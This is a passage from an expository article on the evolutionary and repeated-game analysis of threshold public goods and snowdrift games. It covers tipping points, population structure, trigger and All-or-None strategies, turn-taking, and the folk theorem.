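| 5 | 1 | 84%, 100% | 76%, 100% | 71%, 100% |

In the stable mixture at r = 3 and m = 4, about 95 per cent of groups reach the threshold. Contributors and non-contributors both earn 1.77 on average, compared with 2 if the whole population contributed.

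The stable mixture appears abruptly as the multiplier r rises. At m = 4, it appears as soon as r passes 2.44, with contributors making up 80 per cent of the population. Bach, Helvik and Christiansen (2006), in *The evolution of n-player cooperation*, found the same kind of abrupt boundary in a three-player threshold game. The jump makes a decline hard to reverse. If r drops from 3 to 2.4, contributing starts to disappear, and restoring r to 3 reverses this only if more than 64 per cent of the population still contribute.

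### Why random groups fail at r = 2

In a single round, the running example at m = 4 has equilibria with four contributors, but only if the players know which four will contribute. Players who meet at random know only the share of contributors in the population.

Even the best possible share of contributors does not make up for this. When 80 per cent contribute, the average group has the four contributors it needs, but only 41 per cent of groups have exactly four. Another 33 per cent have five, so one player could have kept their coin, and 26 per cent have three or fewer, so every coin contributed is lost.

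A rule such as "contribute unless you arrived last" would avoid the waste by assigning roles, but the replicator model above cannot include it because its players either always contribute or never do. Two changes to the game remove the need for roles. At m = 5, every member must contribute, and contributing can persist at r = 2 once more than 84 per cent of players contribute. At r = 3, the gains of successful groups outweigh the losses of those that fail.

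### The snowdrift game: a stable mixture and then a tipping point

In the snowdrift game, a contributor gains the benefit b only when pivotal, but always bears some of the cost. With the convention that the actual diggers split c even when they fail, the payoff difference is

f_C − f_D = b × Pr(exactly m − 1 others contribute) − c[1 − (1 − x)ⁿ]/(nx).

The last term is a digger's average share of the cost. Without a threshold, this is the model in Zheng, Yin and colleagues' *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (2008). When diggers are rare, a digger is almost always pivotal and earns more than the drivers who wait, so digging spreads from any positive share. In the running example, the share of diggers settles at 26 per cent, which is also the probability of digging in the single-round symmetric equilibrium, because a random driver from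 that population is as likely to dig as a player in that equilibrium. Souza and colleagues found that the stable share falls as groups grow and rises with the benefit relative to the cost.

With a threshold of 2 or more, the population still has a stable mixture if the cost is not too high, but it also has a tipping point below that mixture. In the running example, the tipping point and the stable share of diggers are 15 and 58 per cent at m = 2, 31 and 83 per cent at m = 3, and 46 and 97 per cent at m = 4. At m = 5 the tipping point is 63 per cent, and a population that starts above it ends up with everybody digging. A higher threshold therefore leads to more contributors once the population passes the tipping point, but it also raises the tipping point. Contributing can spread from almost no diggers only at m = 1.

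Souza and colleagues show the same pattern for groups of 20. Under their convention, each digger whose effort fails loses c/m. The percentages in this table come from their equations with b = 2c. The last column gives the highest cost-to-benefit ratio at which contributing can persist.

| m (n = 20) | Tipping point | Stable share | Critical c/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6% | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | 15% | 0.86 |
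| 5 | 11% | 38% | 1.23 |
| 10 | 30% | 67% | 1.95 |
| 15 | 52% | 90% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 82% | 100% | 20 |

A critical ratio of cost to benefit provably exists for every threshold between 1 and n. Above this ratio, the share of contributors has no resting point between 0 and 1. At the critical ratio it has one, which is unstable, and below it there are a tipping point and a stable mixture. For larger thresholds the critical ratio is greater than 1, so contributing can persist even when the whole job costs more than it is worth to any one player. For example, an Amish church could cost three times what it is worth to each member and still get built if it took fifteen of every twenty members to build it, because no builder would bear more than a fifteenth of the cost. A threshold of 2 lowers the critical ratio to 0.86, because two contributors save little by sharing the work and risk working in vain.

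As Souza and colleagues note, the results are qualitatively the same if failed diggers split c among themselves instead of losing c/m each, but the tipping point changes. In the running example at m = 4, it is 46 per cent when failed diggers split the full cost and 37 per cent when each loses c/m. The stable share is 97 per cent in both cases, because hardly any groups fail at that share.

### Small populations

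The replicator equation assumes an infinite population. In a small population, a contributor often shares a group with the free riders whose earnings it must match to be copied, and its contributions raise those earnings. If the whole population forms a single group, free riders always earn more than contributors, so free riding spreads by copying even when it leaves everyone worse off.

Suppose that a population of five plays the public goods example at m = 4, and four contribute. If one of the four stops, that player's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0. The payoffs of the three who still contribute fall to −1, so the player who stopped is now the one worth copying. Pacheco's and Souza's groups both call this "spite", after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who noted in 1970 that a behaviour can spread because it harms others more than the individual who does it.

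Pacheco and colleagues show that in the game without a threshold, contributors in a population of size Z do better than free riders only if the multiplier r exceeds n/(1 − (n − 1)/(Z − 1)). For groups of five in a population of 50, the finite population size raises the required multiplier from 5 to 5.44.

With a threshold, contributors earn more than free riders over a narrower range in a finite population than in an infinite one. In the public goods game with n = 5, m = 4 and r = 3, if groups are drawn without replacement from a population of 50, contributors earn more when there are between 33 and 44 of them, or 66 to 88 per cent. In an infinite population, where the binomial probabilities apply, the range is 64 to 93 per cent. In a population of 10, contributors never earn more than free riders.

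The snowdrift game behaves similarly. Souza and colleagues found that groups of 20 in a population of 50 have roughly the same resting points as in an infinite population. With the threshold fixed at 5 and the benefit at five times the cost, raising the group size from 10 to 40 in the same population shrank the range in which contributing is advantageous. As the group size approaches the population size, the range vanishes whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. This result fits poorly with their own example of an Amish community building a church, because the whole community takes part. They suggest that such communities enforce participation by other means.

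A finite population never settles permanently in a mixture of contributors and non-contributors. If its members only copy each other, chance eventually leaves it with all contributors or none, and it stays that way because there is nobody different to copy. This can take extremely long, and until then the population tends to stay close to the stable share of contributors.

### When failure brings a loss

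Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, study groups that contribute to avoid a disaster. Every player starts with an endowment, and a contributor gives up a fraction c of it. If fewer than m contribute, then with some probability, the risk, everybody loses what they have left. Contributing pays when

risk × Pr(exactly m − 1 others contribute) > c.

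This is the game with a fixed benefit and unshared costs, where the benefit is the expected loss that success prevents. The ratio of cost to risk must therefore be lower than a player's highest probability of being pivotal, which occurs when the share of contributors is (m − 1)/(n − 1).

Santos and Pacheco's main example has groups of six, a threshold of three and a contribution of 10 per cent. The probability of being pivotal is at most 0.35, so contributing dies out from any starting share of contributors below 100 per cent if the risk is below about 29 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, the tipping point is 20 per cent and the stable share is 63 per cent. If disaster is certain after a failure, they are 12 and 74 per cent. A higher risk thus lowers the tipping point and raises the stable share, whereas a higher threshold raises both, as it does in the snowdrift game.

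Their payoffs do not quite match their description, though. A contributor whose group fails and who then loses everything should end up with nothing, like a free rider, but Santos and Pacheco's formula also subtracts the contribution, which leaves the contributor below zero. Without that subtraction, the tipping point at a risk of 50 per cent falls from 20 to about 13 per cent, and there is no tipping point if disaster is certain. Their estimates of how hard it is for contributing to get started are therefore on the high side.

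Santos and Pacheco found that in a population of 50 whose members sometimes change behaviour at random, high risk leads to widespread contributing whatever share contributes at the start. Random changes occasionally push the share of contributors above the tipping point. The stable share is far above that point, so falling back below it takes a much larger change.

Risk and cost can change with behaviour. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) models a population in which both rise as free riders become more common. By the condition above, rising risk encourages contributing and rising cost discourages it, so contributing recovers from a decline only if risk grows faster than cost.

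### Fixed networks

Neighbours meet the same people repeatedly, unlike drivers at a crossroads, who meet at random. Researchers model these repeated meetings by placing players on a network in which each player's group consists of that player and their direct neighbours. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) shows that, in the ordinary public goods game, contributing can succeed on almost all networks when payoffs only weakly influence whom players copy.

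Results for the snowdrift game without a threshold are mixed. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2012), in *Collective Evolutionary Dynamics and Spatial Reciprocity under the N-Person Snowdrift Game*, simulated groups of five on a regular network of 1,000 players. When the cost was below about 0.3 of the benefit, contributors survived by clustering together and did better on the network than in random groups. At higher costs, most populations ended with nobody contributing. The running example is in this higher range, with a cost of half the benefit, although 26 per cent of drivers would still dig in random groups.

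Fixed networks usually make contributing harder to sustain in games with a threshold. In *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs*, Mikkelsen and Bach (2016) simulated the game with a fixed benefit and unshared costs among 300 players on several kinds of network, and recorded how high the cost could go before contributing collapsed. It usually collapsed at a lower cost than in random groups, and at a lower cost still when a player's neighbours were also each other's neighbours. Players on these clustered networks behaved as if they belonged to a much smaller population.

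Mikkelsen and Bach attribute the collapse to chance. As long as some players contribute, the number of contributors in a group varies, and this variation can push the population below its tipping point. Once nobody contributes, the variation ends and contributing cannot return. Chance has the opposite effect in Santos and Pacheco's small populations, probably because their players also start contributing at random, so a population of free riders always has a few contributors to copy.

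The two pairs of researchers also disagree about networks in which some players have many more neighbours than others. Santos and Pacheco found that such networks increase the stable share of contributors, while Mikkelsen and Bach found no similar benefit. One likely reason is that they compare earnings differently. Santos and Pacheco add up what a player earns in all of their groups, so well-connected contributors look very successful and many others copy them. Mikkelsen and Bach use the average payoff per game, which removes that advantage.

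## What repetition sustains in a fixed group

Neighbours who share a lane every winter can each base this week's digging on what the others did last week, which the copying models leave out. Suppose the same five players meet repeatedly, another round follows each one with probability δ, and everyone sees who contributed. A free rider then loses future benefits if the others respond by withdrawing their own contributions.

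### Trigger strategies in the public goods game

A simple way to respond is a trigger strategy: contribute until someone fails to, then stop for good. If all five players use it, everybody contributes in every round unless one of them finds it worthwhile to drop out. Let u_C be a player's payoff per round while everybody contributes, u_D the payoff in the round in which that player alone drops out, and u_N the payoff in every round after that. A player who keeps contributing has an average discounted payoff of u_C. One who drops out has (1 − δ)u_D + δu_N. Contributing is therefore at least as good if

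δ ≥ (u_D − u_C)/(u_D − u_N).

In the public goods game with a threshold of at most n − 1, full contribution pays rc − c, dropping out pays rc(n − 1)/n, and after the breakdown everyone gets 0. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

In the example the three payoffs are 1, 1.6 and 0, so δ must be at least 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. A player who drops out gains 0.6 once and loses 1 in every later round. At δ = 0.375 a player expects 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 later rounds, so the gain equals the expected loss. A group can therefore sustain full contribution even if it expects to play only 1.6 rounds, including the present one.

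The threshold m does not appear in the condition when it is 4 or less. If one of five contributors drops out, the remaining four still meet the threshold, so the free rider collects 1.6 whether m is 1 or 4. At m = 5 the remaining four miss the threshold and the player who dropped out gets 0 instead of 1, so players need no patience to sustain full contribution.

The threat to stop contributing is credible because it is an equilibrium of the single round for nobody to contribute. No other punishment could lower the required δ, because a player who never contributes earns at least 0 in every round, and the trigger strategy already reduces a free rider's payoff to 0.

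### The snowdrift game: an empty threat at m = 1

In the snowdrift game, each driver gets b − c/n = 1.8 when everyone digs, and a driver who drops out gets b = 2 if the other four can clear the road. If the drivers then refused ever to dig again, the deviator would get 0 from then on, and a δ of (2 − 1.8)/2 = 0.1 would be enough to deter dropping out.

At m = 1 nobody should believe that threat, because any driver would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck, and the others cannot stop them. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) defines a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. In the snowdrift game without a threshold, this value is b − c, which is 1 in the example.

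A credible punishment must therefore leave somebody digging. The harshest one for the deviator is the single-round equilibrium in which the deviator digs alone for ever while the other four sit in their cars. Dropping out then saves c/n once and costs c − c/n in each later round, so the condition is

δ ≥ 1/n,

or 0.2 for five drivers. Neither b nor c matters here. This punishment does need the drivers to agree on who deserves it. If they instead fall back on the symmetric equilibrium of the single round, everyone averages about 1.40 afterwards and full contribution needs a δ of about 0.33.

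From m = 2 onwards nobody digging is an equilibrium of the single round. The reservation value falls from 1 to 0, and the threat that was empty at m = 1 now works. The condition for any threshold from 2 to n − 1 is

δ ≥ c/(nb),

which gives 0.1. At m = n no patience is necessary, as in the public goods game. The convention about what failed diggers pay makes no difference, since nobody digs during the punishment.

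So the permanently blocked road, which made the threshold look harmful in a single round, makes it useful in a repeated game. The threshold halves the required δ in the example, and in general multiplies it by c/b. The gain is modest because the required patience was already low, and it disappears if the job costs more than it is worth to any one player. Hovi's fishermen would never build a lighthouse alone, so their threat to leave the coast dark is credible without a threshold.

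### A compulsory minimum for each person

İriş (2025), in *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game*, finds that a rule guaranteeing some contributions can do harm in the long run. Players in the model choose how much to give. A contract obliges each of them to give at least a minimum amount, and they voluntarily sustain a higher, agreed level through trigger strategies. Examples of this arrangement include a homeowners' association whose members pay fees and also do voluntary work, and NATO, whose members fund a small compulsory budget and make much larger voluntary contributions.

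In a single round, such a minimum helps because players would otherwise give less. In a repeated game, it changes two of the three payoffs in the condition for δ. A deviator must still give the minimum, so u_D falls and deviating becomes less tempting. But everyone also gives the minimum after cooperation breaks down, so u_N rises and the punishment becomes milder. The required δ falls if the first effect is larger and rises if the second is.

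İriş could not determine the sign of the net effect for a general utility function, and so evaluated it numerically for several specific ones. The required δ rose in every case. The main specification covered groups of two to a million players. In it, a player with income w who contributes g gets a utility of w − g + a ln G, where G is the total contribution and a is the weight on the public good.

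With five players, a = 1 and an agreed contribution of 0.8 each, the players would give 0.2 each if they did not cooperate, and the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.42. If a contract forces everyone to give at least 0.5, the gain from a single deviation falls from 0.58 to 0.22. The loss in each later round falls proportionately more, from 0.79 to 0.17, so the required δ rises to 0.57. A group with δ = 0.5 could therefore keep the agreement only without the contract.

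The minimum does harm because returns diminish. The first units of a public good are the most valuable, and the contract protects them from the punishment. In a linear public goods game without a threshold, where every coin is worth the same, the minimum would have no effect. If each player had to give at least g out of a possible c, a player who dropped to the minimum would gain (1 − r/n)(c − g) once and lose (r − 1)(c − g) in every later round. Raising g shrinks both amounts in the same proportion, so the required δ stays at 0.375.

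A minimum *number* of contributors can make the punishment harsher, because it obliges nobody to contribute and leaves the group with nothing once cooperation has broken down. In the snowdrift game, moving from m = 1 to m = 2 removes the floor under a deviator's payoff, whereas İriş's contract raises it. In the public goods game, a threshold below n changes neither the temptation nor the punishment.

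İriş's result also depends on whether the players can agree to contribute more than the minimum. If they cannot, the contract has no voluntary cooperation to undermine, and the minimum only helps. İriş gives taxes as the obvious example, since citizens would be very unlikely to finance large public goods voluntarily.

### Taking turns

Besides full contribution, a fixed group can sustain rotation, in which exactly m players contribute in each round and the members take turns. In the public goods game with m greater than n/r, every contributor is pivotal and each round is an equilibrium by itself. Rotation therefore works at any δ, even if the players care nothing about the future.

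If players take turns so that m of the n contribute in each round, each earns on average m/n of what full contribution would give. In a group of five with m = 4, a player earns 0.6 in each of the four rounds when they contribute and 1.6 in the fifth, when they do not contribute. The average is 0.8, compared with 1 under full contribution. With m = 3, the average is 0.6.

Without a threshold (m = 1), players with a δ below 0.375 cannot sustain any contributions. A contributor gives up 0.6 now, which at such a δ is worthwhile only if the player's later payoffs average more than 1. If k players contribute today, their combined later payoffs must therefore average more than k per round. But a round with k contributors yields a total of exactly k, so some later round would need more than k contributors, and a still later one even more, until the number needed exceeded the size of the group. In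 the public goods game, the threshold matters most for impatient groups, because it raises what they can achieve from nothing to 0.6 or 0.8 each.

At m = 2 the pivotal player loses 0.2 by contributing, so rotation requires some patience. How much depends on the order of turns. If each player's two turns in a cycle of five are back to back, δ must be at least about 0.47. If the turns are spread out, 0.25 is enough, because a round of free riding soon follows each contribution. The table lists the smallest δ for each arrangement in the two running examples, where "any" means that no patience is needed.

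| m | Full contribution, public goods | Rotation, public goods | Average payoff under rotation, public goods | Full contribution, snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.375 | any | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.375 | any | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | any | any (all contribute) | 1 | any |

In the snowdrift game, rotation does not lower the group's average payoff. Drivers who take turns at m = 4 average 1.8, the same as if all five always dug. With a fixed benefit and unshared costs, rotation is better than full contribution, averaging 1.2 per player rather than 1. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that, similarly, mutual cooperation does not maximise the players' payoffs in most two-player snowdrift games.

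Rotation depends on players agreeing whose turn it is, rather than on their patience. Impatient players have a reason to argue about the order. In the m = 4 public goods game at δ = 0.9, the player who rests first averages 0.84 and the one who rests last averages 0.76. At δ = 0.375, the averages are 1.23 and 0.61, because the game will probably end before the last player's turn to rest.

Small groups can sometimes work out whose turn it is to contribute without talking. In *It's Your Turn*, Riyanto and Roy (2017) had groups of three play 30 rounds of a game with a fixed benefit and unshared costs. Among groups whose members all had the same cost, 9 of 13 took perfect turns when one contributor was needed, and 8 of 13 did so when two were needed. Players had sixty seconds to act in each round and saw immediately when someone else contributed, which made coordination much easier than it would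 be if they chose simultaneously.

When costs differed between players and changed from round to round, only one of 27 groups rotated, even though everyone could see the costs. Instead, the players with the lowest costs contributed, which is more efficient and, because costs were redrawn each round, not obviously unfair. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, an experiment with pairs in which one volunteer was enough, also found that turn-taking was the dominant pattern when costs were equal.

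### Mistakes and slack

A rotating group misses the threshold if any player on duty fails to contribute. Suppose that a player who means to contribute fails to do so by mistake in 5 per cent of rounds, and that nobody contributes by accident. At m = 4, all four players on duty contribute in 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, of rounds. If all five players intend to contribute, the group still meets the threshold when one of them fails, so it succeeds in 98 per cent of rounds.

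| Public goods game, 5% errors | Threshold met | Average payoff per player | Payoff without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4, rotation | 81% | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| m = 4, all five intend to contribute | 98% | 0.92 | 1 |
| m = 5, all five intend to contribute | 77% | 0.60 | 1 |

The last row shows a drawback of requiring everyone to contribute. At m = 5, full contribution can be sustained even if players place no value on future rounds, but the round fails if even one player doesn't contribute.

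Errors also weaken the incentive to take one's turn, since a contributor is pivotal only if everyone else on duty contributes. At m = 4 a coin is worth contributing if 1.6(1 − e)³ is at least 1, where e is the error rate, so rotation can be sustained at error rates of up to about 14 per cent. At m = 3, where the pivotal player gains only 0.2, the limit is below 9 per cent.

When everyone contributes, the pot is larger than it needs to be, so the group could tolerate a missed contribution. Under the trigger strategy, however, players stop contributing for good as soon as anyone fails to contribute, even by accident. With five players who each err 5 per cent of the time, the first accident comes after four to five rounds on average. At δ = 0.9, the average discounted payoff is then only 0.30.

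Players can do better if they stop contributing only when the group misses the threshold. At m = 4 this takes two absences in the same round, which happens by accident about once in 44 rounds, and the average payoff at δ = 0.9 rises to 0.77. Deterrence is weaker, because the group usually succeeds despite a lone free rider. But when one player free rides, an accidental absence among the other four makes the group fail, so the chance of failure in that round rises from 2 to 19 per cent. This deters free riding if δ is at least 0.73, compared with 0.38 when players react to every absence.

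Without errors, this rule would not work for m = 4, since a free rider would never cause a failure. Occasional errors by others give each player a reason to contribute. Strategies that resume contributing after a failure can recover more of the lost payoff.

### When players see only the result

In the public goods game, players' own shares tell them how many coins went in, so they can react to either absences or results. With a fixed benefit, a player may learn only whether the group succeeded. Wang and Zudenkova analyse such a game with m = 1 in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (2014). In each round, each member is able to contribute with probability q, and only that member knows whether they can. One contribution is enough, but it costs the contributor more than it returns, so in a single round nobody contributes. One of their examples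 is a file-sharing network in which members who have a file can upload it for those who don't.

Members who can contribute do so until a round passes without the good. They then all stop for T rounds before starting again. Free riding sets off this punishment only if nobody else was able to contribute, which has probability α = (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. When a member who already has the file gets nothing extra from its being shared, cooperation is an equilibrium if

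α[(1 − α)(1 − q)u/c − 1] ≥ (1 − δ)/(δ(1 − δᵀ)),

where u is the benefit to a member who lacks the file and c the cost of sharing it. Take five members, each of whom has the file half the time, with u = 2 and c = 0.25. A member who keeps the file back faces punishment with probability 1/16. If punishment lasts for ever, δ must be at least 0.85. If δ is 0.9, a punishment of ten rounds is enough.

Stopping for good is usually wasteful here because it also punishes the group when nobody has done anything wrong. In the example, all five members lack the file in one round out of 32. Wang and Zudenkova therefore look for the shortest punishment that still deters free riding. They also find that cooperation is easier if members can contribute one after another in random order and stop once somebody has contributed, because this avoids duplicate contributions.

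Their result fits a more general limit on what repetition can achieve. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, study games in which players receive noisy signals that reveal very little about what any one player did. They measure how much the signals reveal using differential privacy, a standard from computer science that limits how much one person's data can change a published result. If the signals are private enough for the given δ, every equilibrium of the repeated game consists of an approximate single-round equilibrium in each round, because players can't punish free riding they can't detect.

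For an ordinary public goods game with many members, this means a return to almost nobody contributing. With a threshold the outcome can be better, because the single round may also have equilibria with exactly m contributors. Pai and colleagues' theorem does not cover a group at such an equilibrium, since it assumes that no player has much effect on anyone else's payoff, and here each contributor determines whether the group reaches the threshold. Rotation would be possible even if the theorem did apply, because following the timetable is in each member's interest in every round, and members could follow it without observing each other.

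Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that when players observe each member with independent noise, cooperation is impossible if the signals carry much less information per player than the discount rate, which measures impatience. They also prove a near converse, a folk theorem for groups whose signals are informative enough.

### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

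The folk theorem is a family of results that game theorists knew informally before anyone published a proof. Its basic form concerns infinitely repeated games whose players observe each other's actions. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium that yields any combination of average payoffs that some sequence of choices could produce, provided each player gets more than their reservation value. The proof generalizes the trigger argument. The players follow an agreed sequence, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to the reservation value forever.

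In this version, as in the snowdrift game at m = 1, carrying out the punishment may hurt the punishers, who would then prefer not to. Fudenberg and Maskin prove a version in which every threat is credible. In games with three or more players, the others hold a deviator's payoff down only long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, and afterwards the punishers receive slightly more than they otherwise would. This works if the group can reward some players without rewarding others. They give a three-player game in which everyone always gets the same payoff, so such rewards are impossible. Each player's reservation value is 0, yet no credible equilibrium gives less than 1/4.

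Threshold games seldom need this construction. In the public goods game at every m, and in the snowdrift game from m = 2, the reservation value and the payoff when nobody contributes are both 0. Players can therefore punish by not contributing, which is already in their interest once the others have stopped. An older theorem by the economist James Friedman is enough. It shows that patient players can sustain any payoffs that are better for all of them than those of some single-round equilibrium, by threatening to return to that equilibrium.

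The folk theorem allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little. Sufficiently patient players in the public goods game at m = 4 can sustain full contribution, rotation, or full contribution in every second round only. The same four players can also always contribute, earning 0.6 each, while the fifth always rests and earns 1.6. Nobody contributing also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Pai and colleagues remark that the theorem can be read as good news, because good outcomes become possible, or as bad news, because the worst equilibrium may be worse than anything in the single round.

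A last round that everybody knows in advance limits the possible outcomes in some games but not in others. In the public goods game with m = 1 or m = 2, free riding is the only equilibrium of the final round. Play in the previous round cannot change this, so the players free ride there too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that games with several single-round equilibria can avoid this unravelling, and the public goods game has several when m > n/r.

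At m = 4, for instance, all five players can contribute until the last two rounds, and exactly four can contribute in each of those. If anyone stops contributing early, nobody contributes in the remaining rounds. This threat is credible because ending with four contributors and ending with none are both equilibria. Without discounting, a player who stops just before the last two rounds gains 0.6 and then loses at least 1.2. Knowing when the game will end therefore reduces the five players' payoffs only slightly at m = 4, but at m = 2 it eliminates all their gains from cooperation.

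Fudenberg and Maskin offer another way around the problem of the last round, which also works when the single round has only one equilibrium. Suppose that each player has a small chance of being someone who keeps to the agreement until another player breaks it, even against their own interest. In a long enough game, ordinary players then also have reason to keep to it most of the time, because breaking it would lose them the cooperation of any such person. The conclusion depends on the kind of unusual behaviour that players suspect in each other, and varying it can again support almost any outcome.

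Neither patience nor a suitable ending determines which equilibrium the players reach. With a threshold of 2 or more, five drivers who expect no help from each other can all stay in their cars every winter, however long they expect to be neighbours, and each will be making the best choice given what the others do.

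## Conditional strategies that forgive, and whether they evolve

A group whose members all use trigger strategies never recovers from a mistake. Players using a more forgiving rule punish briefly and then return to contributing, but the punishment must still be long enough to deter free riding. The best-known rule of this kind for groups is All-or-None, a memory-one strategy in which a player contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if everybody or nobody contributed in the previous round.

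Suppose all five players follow All-or-None and one of them forgets to contribute. The round is mixed, so nobody contributes in the next one. That round is unanimous, so everybody contributes in the round after it. The group loses one round of benefits.

### The two conditions for All-or-None

When the other four players follow All-or-None, either all of them contribute or none do. Let u_C be the payoff when everybody contributes, u_D the payoff of a lone defector, and u_L the payoff of a lone contributor. The payoff is 0 when nobody contributes.

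After a unanimous round, the others are about to contribute. A player who also contributes gets u_C now and u_C in the next round. One who drops out gets u_D now and 0 in the next round, because the mixed round stops everybody. From the third round on, both choices lead to the same payoffs. Dropping out therefore does not pay if

δ ≥ (u_D − u_C)/u_C.

After a mixed round, nobody is supposed to contribute. A player who goes along with this gets 0 now and u_C in the next round. One who contributes alone gets u_L now but makes this round mixed too, so the next round pays 0. Carrying out the punishment is worthwhile if

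δ ≥ u_L/u_C.

| m | Public goods: not dropping out | Public goods: punishing | Snowdrift: not dropping out | Snowdrift: punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | any | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.6 | any | 0.11 | any |
| 5 | any | any | any | any |

In the public goods example, a player who drops out gains 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 but loses 1 in the next round, so δ must be at least 0.6. The trigger strategy needs a δ of only 0.375, because it ends cooperation in all later rounds instead of one. Carrying out the punishment is easy, since a player who contributes alone always loses. In general, one round of punishment works only if δ ≥ (n − r)/(n(r − 1)). With five players and a multiplier below about 1.67, this threshold exceeds 1, so one round of punishment deters nobody, however patient.

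In the snowdrift example, a driver who drops out gains 0.2 and loses 1.8 in the next round, so δ must be at least 0.2/1.8 = 0.11. At m = 1, however, a driver can earn 1 during the punishment by clearing the road alone. Waiting is at least as good only if 1.8δ is at least 1, so δ must be at least 0.56. When m is 2 or more, a lone digger achieves nothing, so δ only has to be at least 0.11.

Unlike the trigger strategy, All-or-None makes the threat of leaving the road blocked credible even at m = 1 if the drivers are patient enough, because a driver who shovels during the punishment prolongs it.

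All-or-None fails in the game with a fixed benefit and unshared costs when b = 2 and c = 1. At any threshold up to 4, a player who stops contributing gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in the next, so δ would have to be 1. A group also cannot combine All-or-None with rotation, because a round with exactly four contributors counts as mixed even though it meets the threshold.

### What a mistake costs

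Suppose again that players fail to contribute in 5 per cent of the rounds in which they mean to, and that nobody contributes by accident. When five players follow All-or-None, all of them contribute in 77 per cent of the rounds in which they try to, and any round with an absence is followed by one round without contributions. At m = 4 and δ = 0.9, their average discounted payoff in the public goods game is 0.77, against 0.30 for players who stop for good after any absence. The patience needed to deter free riding is 0.60, almost the same as without errors, because errors reduce the temptation and the penalty by similar amounts.

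Larger groups pause more often. At the same error rate, a group of five pauses in 18 per cent of its rounds and a group of twenty pauses in 39 per cent. With m = 4 and n = 5, most of these pauses follow rounds in which the group met its threshold, since four contributors were enough.

Pausing only when the group misses the threshold raises the average payoff to 0.90 but no longer deters free riders. Given the others' errors, a free rider gains 0.38 immediately and makes a pause only 16 percentage points more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by at most 0.15. To deter free riding with a short punishment, players therefore have to react to every absence, even when the group still meets the threshold.

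### Reciprocators with a tolerance

In another family of conditional strategies, a reciprocator contributes in the first round, and afterwards contributes if at least k members of the group, including itself, did so in the previous round. The value of k sets the reciprocator's tolerance, with a lower k tolerating more free riders. This k is separate from the threshold m and matters even in a game without a threshold.

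If k = n, reciprocators stop contributing as soon as anyone fails to contribute. With k = 5, the rule amounts to the trigger strategy. It deters free riders at δ ≥ 0.375, but a single error ends cooperation, which resumes only if all five players contribute by accident in the same round.

If k = m, reciprocators continue as long as the group meets its threshold, so up to n − m players can free ride. With k = m = 4, five reciprocators keep contributing after a single error. But any one of them can then free ride in every round and earn 1.6 while the other four keep contributing, so five reciprocators are not in equilibrium.

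Four reciprocators and a permanent free rider are in equilibrium. If any of the four stops contributing, the group misses the threshold in that round and the other three stop afterwards, so the benefit is lost in that round and all later ones. Each reciprocator therefore earns 0.6 by continuing to contribute and 0 by stopping.

The table shows how patient exactly k reciprocators must be to keep contributing in the public goods example when the other 5 − k players always free ride.

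| Tolerance k | Free riders tolerated | Smallest δ if m is below k | Smallest δ if m = k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.375 | any |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | any |
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | any |
| 2 | 3 | impossible | impossible |

If m is below k, a reciprocator who stops contributing still collects a share of the others' contributions for one round. With k = 4 and m = 3, for example, stopping earns 1.2 now and nothing later, while continuing earns 0.6 in every round, so continuing is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.5. At k = 2, each of the two contributors puts in 1 and gets back 0.8, so cooperation can't be sustained at any δ.

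A tolerance below the threshold is harmful. With m = 4 and k = 3, three reciprocators would each lose 1 in every round, because there are enough of them to keep each other contributing but too few to produce any benefit.

### Reciprocators in a population

Whether reciprocators can spread is a separate question from whether a group of them is stable. Suppose everyone is either a reciprocator or an unconditional free rider. Players form random groups of five, play a repeated game within their group, and then copy those who earned more.

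*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* shows that the ordinary repeated public goods game, which has no threshold, is equivalent to a single round of a threshold game. Reciprocators contribute in every round if at least k of them meet; otherwise they contribute once, lose a little and stop. The later rounds therefore produce a benefit only when at least k reciprocators are present, even though every contribution is productive. As in other threshold games, the population has a tipping point, and reciprocators can persist only if the expected number of rounds exceeds a critical value.

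Adding a production threshold of m = 4 changes only the payoffs within each round, so the same calculation works for both games. It gives the following values for the running example. The percentages are the tipping point and the stable share of reciprocators if groups play ten rounds on average.

| Tolerance k | Rounds needed, no threshold | Ten rounds, no threshold | Rounds needed, m = 4 | Ten rounds, m = 4 |
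|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 51%, 100% | 1.4 | 50%, 100% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 37%, 75% | 3.4 | 41%, 79% |
| 3 | 43 | none | impossible | none |

A threshold helps reciprocators whose tolerance matches it. With k = 4, they need 3.4 rounds on average instead of 5.6, because a fourth contributor gains in the first round as well as later ones. But in a ten-round game the threshold slightly raises the tipping point, because reciprocators in groups with too few of them lose their whole first-round contribution instead of getting part of it back.

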